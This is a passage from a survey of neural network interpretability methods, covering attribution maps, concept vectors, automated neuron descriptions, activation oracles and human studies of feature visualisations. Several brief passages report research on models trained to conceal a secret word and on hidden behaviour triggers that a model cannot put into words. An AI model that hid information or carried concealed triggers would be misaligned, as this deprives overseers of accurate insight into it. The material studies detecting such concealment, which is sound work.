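Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had already objected to an earlier version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They noted that nearly 80% of the pixels in its pictures of handwritten digits were black. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution from every network, which makes any two maps look alike. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation between maps fell to about 0.4, roughly what they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. When they kept the signs, the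 correlation was zero even with the black pixels included. They argued that the experiment had not shown the maps to be untrustworthy, but they did not claim that the maps were trustworthy. They agreed that the displays needed work, since people look at the picture and not at the numbers.

Later replies criticised the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the test's results depend partly on how researchers randomise the weights.

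Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a map of pure noise would pass these checks easily, because it changes every time. They also argued that a good map should keep some of its structure when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the map whether the later layers are trained or random. In their comparison, guided backpropagation was clearly better than plain or integrated gradients at identifying regions whose removal changed the output.

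These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. But a map that stays the same when every weight in the network is randomised still can't be evidence of what the network learned.

### Impossibility results

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer practical questions, such as whether a higher credit score would raise someone's chance of a loan. They proved that no complete and linear method can be relied on to do better than guessing. This result covers both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

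Attributions that satisfy completeness depend on the whole difference in output from the baseline, so they can be the same for two functions that behave differently near the input. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any moderately flexible class of models, such as neural networks, contains pairs like this.

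The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods might still do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images they were also close to guessing.

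The exceptions are linear models, for which all the methods work, and sufficiently small changes, for which plain gradients work. For anything else, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and recording the model's output. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels changed the output by more than 1%.

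This is a strong case against reading "positive attribution" as "more of this would help", but it doesn't show that integrated gradients calculates its sum incorrectly. Someone can still use the method to see how the differences between a labrador photograph and a black image affect the network's output.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose two features nearly always appear together, and two equally accurate models each rely on a different one. A ranking that puts one feature above the other must either change from model to model or be wrong about one of the models. Averaging over many models avoids this, but the average may not describe any particular model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, and proves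 that group scores can work for simple functions on which individual scores fail. For a photograph, this would mean giving an animal's whole snout one score instead of dividing the score among thousands of pixels.

### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly accurate heat map shows only where in an image the evidence was, not which property of that place counted as evidence. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three faces that a network sorted into age groups. The heat map highlights the area around the eyes in all three, but the network apparently used large irises to recognise a small child, visible whites and eyebrows for someone in their late twenties, and wrinkles for someone over sixty.

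The same thing happened with birds. For a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the map marked the black eye and a red stripe on the head, but it did not show whether their colour or their shape mattered. Maps for other birds also nearly always marked the head or upper body.

### Concept activation vectors

One way to ask about a property is to define it with examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used this method to measure how much the concept "striped" matters to the class "zebra":

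1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. A few dozen can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along v.

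The last step is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Here a is the list of activations for photograph x, and h is the zebra score as a function of those activations. If the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more stripiness would raise the score. The method reports the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive, which gives one number for the whole class, unlike a heat map, which describes one picture.

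Any two sets of photographs will produce some vector, even if the "concept" set is random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 50%. Stripes passed this test for zebras, as did red for fire engines.

With concept vectors, a person starts with a concept and chooses photographs to define it for the network, whereas a gallery starts with a unit and uses photographs to describe it. This lets people ask about concepts that matter to them, including ones the network's designers never labelled, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to ask about. The vector also picks up whatever else the chosen photographs have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

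In *Probing the Probes* (November 2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested how serious this problem is. They fitted vectors for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the network ResNet50. On new photographs, the vectors detected whether the object was present with 81% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then collected photographs without the object that the first vector had wrongly accepted, such as pictures with no horses that it had classified as "horse", and fitted a second vector to those. This second vector still detected the real object with 74% accuracy.

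The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random ones, the accuracy of the standard vectors fell from 83% to 55%. Images synthesised to activate the "car" vector contained roads and vegetation. Checking another method in this way is a good use of feature visualisation.

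Pictures with random backgrounds are unusual, which may explain some of that fall. The 74% result doesn't have this weakness, and it shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that a vector represents the intended concept. Training the vector to match the object's outline helped a little. The best version scored 61% on random backgrounds, but only 73% on ordinary ones.

In a more favourable result, moving along the "dog" vector raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with near 50% for most other classes. The vectors evidently carried some information about dogs, mixed with information about where people photograph them.

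### Choosing examples by how the network used a unit

Achtibat and colleagues start from the network's own units instead. Their method, concept relevance propagation, builds on an older one that passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. The older method divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that contributed to it, until the shares reach the pixels. Concept relevance propagation blocks all but one channel in a chosen layer, so the resulting heat map shows only the relevance that passed through that channel.

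For the northern flicker, this gave several maps instead of a single one centred on the head. A channel for dotted texture covered the body and contributed most to the answer. Other channels responded to red spots and black eyes, and the channel for red spots also responded to a stripe in the tail that was not obvious in the ordinary map.

Achtibat and colleagues interpret each channel by finding real photographs in which it was most relevant to the output, rather than those in which it was most active. For example, a fur channel might respond strongly to a fur coat in a picture that the network labels "sofa", but add nothing to the sofa score. Ranking by activation would include that picture, while ranking by relevance to "dog" would favour pictures in which fur helped the network recognise a dog. The same channel can therefore have different examples for each class.

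This relates a gallery much more closely to the network's decision, but it is also subject to the uncertainty of attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the older method can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, though versions of it did well in Binder and colleagues' tests with covered regions. Channel names such as "red spot" are still a person's interpretation of the examples.

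### Changing a feature and watching the output

To test what a feature causes, a researcher picks a direction v, adds some multiple of it to the activations, and lets the rest of the network run as usual:

a′ = a + βv

A positive β strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The input and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from changing the feature. Concept activation vectors are used to predict the effect of a very small change of this kind, whereas an intervention makes an actual change so that its effect can be measured.

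*SALVE* changes the weights instead, which makes the edit permanent. It weakens each connection between a unit and the output according to how much the unit takes part in the feature:

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is the unit's part in the feature and α is the strength of the edit. One test picture contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network labelled it "church". Either turning down the church feature or turning up the golf-ball feature changed the label to "golf ball". Across the test set, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Adding a direction to the activations gave similar results.

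A second feature in the same network responded to tower-like shapes. When *SALVE* suppressed it, accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches. The photographs that activated the feature most strongly showed both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, so a person looking only at these photographs would reasonably expect both classes to depend on it.

A gallery of images that excite a feature can't show whether the feature affects the network's output, because it records only what happens before the feature responds. If every connection leading out of a tower feature were set to zero, the same photographs would still excite it in the same order, as would the same synthesised images, but the feature would no longer affect any answer. Two features can therefore have identical galleries even when one determines the output and the other has no effect on it. Covering the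 tower in a photograph with a grey square doesn't distinguish them either, because this removes the evidence for many features at once.

Interventions can also mislead. The small effect on churches doesn't prove that the network doesn't use their towers. *SALVE* suggests that it can use other evidence, such as stained glass, so the tower feature might matter a great deal without it. A large edit can also produce activations that never occur with real photographs, much as a grey square produces an unnatural picture.

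Features also share units, so weakening one may disturb others. Suppressing the tower feature slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws. *SALVE* takes this as a sign that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against a chainsaw. But the edit also weakened the other features that share those units, which could have caused the same small change.

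## The case for written descriptions

Galleries, heat maps and interventions all take time to examine, and large models have far too many features for anyone to look at each one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Spending a minute on each neuron's top passages would take a person about two and a half working years. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of a newer model can have 262,000 features. Written descriptions are quicker to read and search, and computers can write them.

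### Matching units to a list of labels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues labelled the units of image networks automatically. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, in which people had marked where each of about 1,200 concepts appeared, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects.

The method measures how well each unit's activation map outlines each concept. It finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions and keeps the positions above that level as the unit's region, M. It then compares M with the region L that people labelled with the concept, counting pixels across the whole collection:

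IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M, L or both)

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit's region covers 1,000 pixels, the labelled snouts cover 1,500, and the two share 500, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score, provided it is above 0.04. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area.

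Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people 15 image patches per unit and asking whether the label described most of them. Among units that people could interpret, the labels passed this test 71% of the time in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early classifier, and 37% of the time in the first. Labels written by people passed 91% and 82% of the time in the same two layers.

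The researchers also mixed the units of that last layer together at random, without losing any information, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The labels therefore fitted the original units much better than they would have fitted random directions.

However, a unit that responds to something missing from Broden can't get the right label, even if the pattern is obvious to a person. Some newer methods still choose from a list but adapt it to each picture. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes a photograph that a network labelled "cat". An older method, which matched the whole photograph to phrases, produced the explanation "cushions". The paper's method uses integrated gradients to find the six units or features that contributed most to the answer, synthesises an image that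 excites them, and picks the phrases that best match that image. It produced "whisker spots". The method can only choose from about 130 phrases that language models suggest for each photograph.

### Letting a language model write the description

A language model can write a description without any list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2. The procedure has four steps:

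1. Collect passages that activate the neuron strongly, and record its activation at every token.
2. Show the passages and activations to GPT-4 and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give only the description to a second model, the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

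With actual activations aᵢ, predictions pᵢ, and averages ā and p̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Suppose a neuron responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The text is "Don't stop at the stop", with each word as one token, and the simulator works from one of two descriptions:

| | Don't | stop | at | the | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
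| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "'stop' after a negative" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three rows average 2, 4 and 2. The broad description scores 60/√(48 × 120) = 0.79 and the accurate one 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97.

The broad description scores well even on this text, which contains a counterexample. On "Please don't stop the music", both descriptions would get the same score, because the only "stop" follows "don't". Most passages that strongly activate the neuron will be like this one. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, therefore considers simulation scoring biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards a description for covering everything that activates the neuron and hardly penalises it for covering too much. Leo Gao, a researcher on the GPT-2 project, discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice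 that the descriptions tended to be too broad.

Most descriptions scored badly. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

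*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also from 2023, tested the most confident of these descriptions more strictly. It checked whether each neuron activated on all and only the text about the described concept, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used that concept. Even these descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model used the concepts.

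Newer models write better descriptions than GPT-4. But the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, like galleries of images, can't show the neuron's effects. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might make the model capitalise the next word, or help it count sentences.

### Descriptions of what a feature does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote descriptions from a feature's effect on the output instead. One of their methods, VocabProj, uses the matrix W with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for every token. Multiplying the feature's direction v by this matrix shows which tokens the feature promotes directly:

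token scores = W · norm(v)

Here norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before this step. The other method, TokenChange, runs 32 random prompts with and without the feature turned up, and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average. A language model then writes a description from the list. VocabProj needs only one multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with the feature. TokenChange includes their effect because it changes the feature while the model runs.

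Two tests checked whether a description fit the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge model read three sets of texts, each produced while a different feature was turned up, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

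Descriptions based on top passages usually did better on the input test, and output-based ones did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds usually gave the best results on both tests. But the input test is easy to pass, because a slightly higher average is enough.

A feature responds to earlier parts of the network and affects later parts, and nothing in training requires its input and output to concern the same subject. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output descriptions for 100 features, including the one that responds to business competition and promotes talk of war. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation.

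Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found even more disagreement. Of 215 features with good descriptions of both sides, 70.7% had different meanings at the input and output. The two meanings were usually clearly connected. For example, a feature that responded to tourism promoted "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", and one that responded to "alone" promoted "horrible" and "cruel". For 7% of the features, the researchers found no connection. One of these responded to "progress" and promoted British words such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The researchers sorted the features with a language model's help, and someone else might sort them differently.

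Output-based descriptions can also help researchers find activating inputs that a search has missed. Some sparse autoencoder features are called dead because nothing in a large collection of text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output descriptions and promoted tokens to write new prompts for such features. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its other layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

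### Agents that run their own tests

Someone who thinks a unit responds to snouts can test the idea on new pictures. Agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, can now do this as well. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an agent called MAIA, which can fetch a unit's top photographs, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's activation on the results. MAIA could, for example, remove the snout from a photograph of a dog and check whether the activation falls. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on the same tools.

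These tests cost money. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that MAIA, running on a 2024 model, cost about $65 for 100 units of a ResNet and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. About 10 of the ResNet units and 20 of the transformer units needed another run because the first produced no description. At the ResNet's 65 cents per unit, describing as many units as GPT-2 has neurons would cost about $200,000.

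Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built an agent that describes language model features. It starts with four possible descriptions, based on the ten passages that activate a feature most. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the description. The agent tested one feature whose published description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature responded to "can't" but not at all to "won't" or "don't".

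Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia, a public database of automatic descriptions, on 120 features from three models. They measured whether new text written from a description activated the feature. In one layer, Neuronpedia's descriptions scored 0.12 and the agent's scored 0.67, and the agent also scored higher in the other eleven layers. The agent's descriptions were only a little better at predicting activations on existing text, scoring between 0.65 and 0.83 depending on the layer, compared with 0.52 to 0.70 for Neuronpedia's. The agent's larger advantage on the first test may be partly because it revises its descriptions using a very similar test.

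An agent that tries only texts it expects to succeed can miss cases that its description wrongly leaves out. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) therefore tests each idea on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, combines the two kinds of evidence in one score:

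input score = 2AB / (A + B)

A is the share of matching texts that activate the feature, and B is the share of near misses that do not. For the "stop" neuron, the description "the word 'stop'" would lower A because the matching texts would include sentences about bus stops, which don't activate the neuron. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" would lower B because "won't stop" would count as a near miss even though it activates the neuron. If A is 0.3 and B is 1, the score is 0.46, well below their ordinary average of 0.65, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other.

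On 100 features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Its score for describing outputs was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. On a smaller sample of 25 features, a general coding agent with no spending limit reached 94.0% on inputs, but it used about 17 times as many tokens per feature as DAFI.

Language models write both the descriptions and the test texts, so both could have the same blind spot. The input score, however, uses measured activations, which fluent writing can't change. The output score depends partly on a language model's judgement. When Liu and colleagues had a different model repeat that judgement, it agreed on 87% of the passes and failures.

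### Translating activations directly into words

All these methods infer a feature's meaning from examples of its behaviour. Some newer methods put the activations themselves into a language model and train it to describe them.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add a feature's direction to a model's activations while it reads a fixed prompt, and train the model's later layers to describe the feature. After training, the model can describe new features without example passages. Their largest model, with 27 billion weights, gave descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of well-described features from one of its earlier layers, but for only about 25% from a late layer. A model with one billion weights reached at most 7% in its last tested layer. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from language models that read top passages, so the trained models may have learned mistakes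 from them.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about a model's activations, such as whether the text it was processing was positive. They used about a million examples with known answers. They then tested the oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It often answered even when it had little evidence, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty.

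An oracle might also work out what text the model was reading and guess the answer from that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people and then showed them only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered questions about the facts correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the oracle training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides clearer evidence from a related method. It used three copies of the same model, each trained to hide one of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The copies all read the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why the descriptions of their activations named different words.

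That related method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

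loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that in a natural language autoencoder, English replaces a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features, so nobody has to label the features afterwards. The method describes the model's state at one token of one text, rather than everything that a unit responds to.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions removed 60% to 80% of the error that comes from always guessing the average activation. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse. Most of the information was therefore in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code between the two copies like the one Milli and colleagues' teacher and student networks used.

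The researchers also tested whether the descriptions captured something the model used. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then rebuilt activations from both versions. When they added the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own, it stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time.

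However, individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Such a mistake can still help rebuild the activation, because it conveys that the subject is Korean history. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also examines what a score for a whole description can show about each claim in it.

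In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more than 75% of the claims in descriptions from four released autoencoders were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Even so, a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained three autoencoders themselves, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the rebuilt activations improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

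Comparing claims with the text is an imperfect check, since a model may be representing something the text doesn't mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly notes that implausible descriptions are unlikely to be true but could be. But this can hardly explain the false quotations and invented names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on general themes and on claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens.

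Lek and colleagues changed the training instead. The usual reward depends on the best single guess at the activation, so a description can add useful information without earning a higher reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of the remaining two directions is still zero, so the best guess is no better. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported claims.

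### What words leave out

A short label leaves out fine visual differences, such as those between GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detectors. Longer descriptions help, though they take more time to read and are harder to search. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares text and images as explanations of the same visual features.

Some concepts that lack a name can still be described in a sentence, such as the one represented by InceptionV1's units that respond to fine detail beside a smooth area. Other concepts may not fit into a sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect output-based descriptions to have trouble with features that track a token's position, because no list of promoted words expresses position well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry about information that a model can use but can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

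Readers also can't check a description on its own. "English negative contractions" sounds just as plausible whether the feature responds to all of them or only to "can't". Readers who could see the activating passages could look for "won't", and a few near misses with their activations would show directly which is true.

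## Which pictures help people predict a unit's response?

Researchers had been making synthesised images for about ten years before anyone measured how well they help people predict the responses of a network's hidden units. Borowski and colleagues did this in 2020 with the two-choice task. They used the recipe from *Feature Visualization* on InceptionV1, the network researchers had tuned it for. They included photographs only as a simple baseline that the synthesised images ought to beat.

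### Photographs as the baseline

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with image networks, and covered 45 channels. Each participant worked with reference photographs, with synthesised reference images, and with no references. Without references they did little better than guessing, so they couldn't reliably answer from the two new photographs alone. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% of the time with photographs. When they were right, they answered an average of 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often very confident.

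The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and covered 80 channels. It varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included images that weakly activate the channel.

| References shown | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment: nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment: one strong | 65% | 73% |

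People did better with photographs than with synthesised images in every version. More references helped with both, but helped more with photographs, so the gap grew from 8 points with a single image to 19 points with the full set. This may be because nine photographs have different backgrounds, which makes whatever they share easier to spot, while nine synthesised images may share many features produced by the synthesis method.

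Experts did no better than laypeople, and the choice of channels made little difference. Critics had suspected that published galleries show only the clearest units, so Borowski and colleagues picked nine of the first 45 channels for being easy to interpret and the other 36 at random. Scores were slightly higher on the hand-picked channels, but people still did better with photographs on those channels.

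The averages don't show how results differed between channels. For one channel, only four of the ten participants were right with synthesised images, while nine were right with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed, apparently because the photographs were so varied that people couldn't tell what they had in common. With only ten answers per channel, some of this may be luck. Still, the differences are a reason to show both kinds of picture, as *Feature Visualization* had recommended and as Borowski and colleagues suggest testing.

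### More networks, and no gain from scale

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and larger networks might be easier to understand. Having more units reduces the need for each one to represent several features, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2023 on nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. Crowd workers judged 84 randomly chosen units per network, with 30 people seeing each unit. About 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed the quality checks.

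Scale didn't make units' responses easier to predict. People scored around 80% with photographs on all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With synthesised images, people tended to score lower on the more accurate networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues synthesised images for seven of the nine networks, leaving out the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for them. Photographs were more helpful on all seven. One of the seven was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, which should reduce the static in its synthesised images. These images were significantly more helpful than those for an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less helpful than photographs.

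People looking at synthesised images made more mistakes and had little sense of when they were making them, which may be more worrying for anyone who relies on these images. Confident answers were more often right on almost every network when people saw photographs, but on two networks at most when they saw synthesised images.

Small differences between networks in this task mean little, because people can score above 50% by elimination, and by different amounts on different networks, as Colin and colleagues showed. In the 2023 data, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on a vision transformer. The order reverses if each score is compared with a baseline, which is what people scored on that network when the strong references were uninformative. The transformer was about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. The finding that scale brought no large improvement is safer, and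 so is the advantage of photographs, because that comparison uses the same units in the same network.

### Less extreme test images

All these scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among those that activate the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a harder version on units from two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP's method. They took the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and the weakly activating one from a similar point at the low end. The reference images stayed the same.

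This is a bigger change than it sounds. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, but ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so nearly 13,000 activate it even more. For a snout unit, the most extreme photograph might be a close-up of a beagle, and the one at the 99th percentile might be a street with a small dog in it.

Scores dropped sharply with photographs as references, and almost to 50% with synthesised images. Zimmermann and colleagues then tried the 95th and 85th percentiles with photographs only, since scores with synthesised images could hardly fall further. Scores fell as the test images became less extreme. The units people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the ones they still understood in the harder versions.

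Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the activations of 15 units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very high activations. If a unit had such a cluster with its own cause, the harder task would be unfair, because reference images from the cluster would not help people predict weaker activations. The finding makes this less likely, though the content of the images could still change gradually as activation falls.

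The 92% from the first experiment measures how well people can tell the photographs a unit responds to most strongly from those it responds to least. Much of that ability disappears within the top 1% of the range, so I would not read the figure as the share of a unit's behaviour that people understand.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Human experiments are expensive. The one on nine networks cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units, while GoogLeNet alone has around 7,000 units. Researchers have therefore used participants' responses to build programs that estimate how people would score.

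*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt. Its program compares each of the two new photographs with the nine strong references and picks the photograph that most resembles any one of them. It measures resemblance by comparing an image network's responses to the photograph and the reference. The program's choices agreed fairly well with people's in the early layers of a ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, where units respond to more complicated things.

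A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, did much better with a measure of similarity that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For a new photograph q and a set of references E, the program first calculates

s(q, E) = average similarity between q and the images in E

It does this for the strongly activating photograph q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻, comparing each with the strong references E⁺ and the weak references E⁻:

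margin = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

Suppose q⁺ is a beagle, with an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ is a bus, with 0.2 and 0.4. The margin is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. A positive margin means that the beagle fits the strong references better than the bus does, which is the right answer. The program turns the margin into a probability of choosing correctly:

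p = σ(α · margin)

Here σ is a function that gives 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches 1 as the margin grows, and α is a constant that sets how quickly it rises. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs. The researchers used 5% of the units to fit α, the only value they fitted to the human data.

The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores on individual units. The maximum possible was about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give only a rough estimate of how interpretable the unit is. For the average scores of whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

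Before collecting new data, the researchers also had the program pick the 42 untested units it predicted would be easiest and the 42 it predicted would be hardest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. It predicted an average score of 0.99 for the easy units in each network, and 0.63 for the hard units in GoogLeNet and 0.59 for those in ResNet-50. When 236 new participants tried the task, their scores were close to these predictions, with a correlation of 0.85 across units.

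This is good evidence that the program can stand in for people on this task. It scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and the results again showed that more accurate networks tend to have less interpretable units. But a program that reproduces people's scores on an easy task has the same flaws as the task. A developer who trained a network to get high scores might end up with units that each respond most strongly to similar-looking photographs, but whose ordinary behaviour is no easier to predict.

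### Matching pictures by appearance

The success of these programs also supports the most serious objection to the comparison, which is that people may choose the right test photograph simply because it looks similar to the reference photographs, without working out what the unit responds to. Synthesised reference images give people much less opportunity to do this, or none.

The design of the first experiments makes this plausible. For each channel, Borowski and colleagues took the strong references and the strong test image from the same 110 of 50,000 photographs. If most of those 110 showed beagles on lawns, a participant could match the lawns. The instructions also encouraged matching. Borowski and colleagues explain on their project's web page that participants were in effect asked which of the two central images was more similar to the strong references. In the 2023 study, crowd workers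 were asked which set of references fitted an image better.

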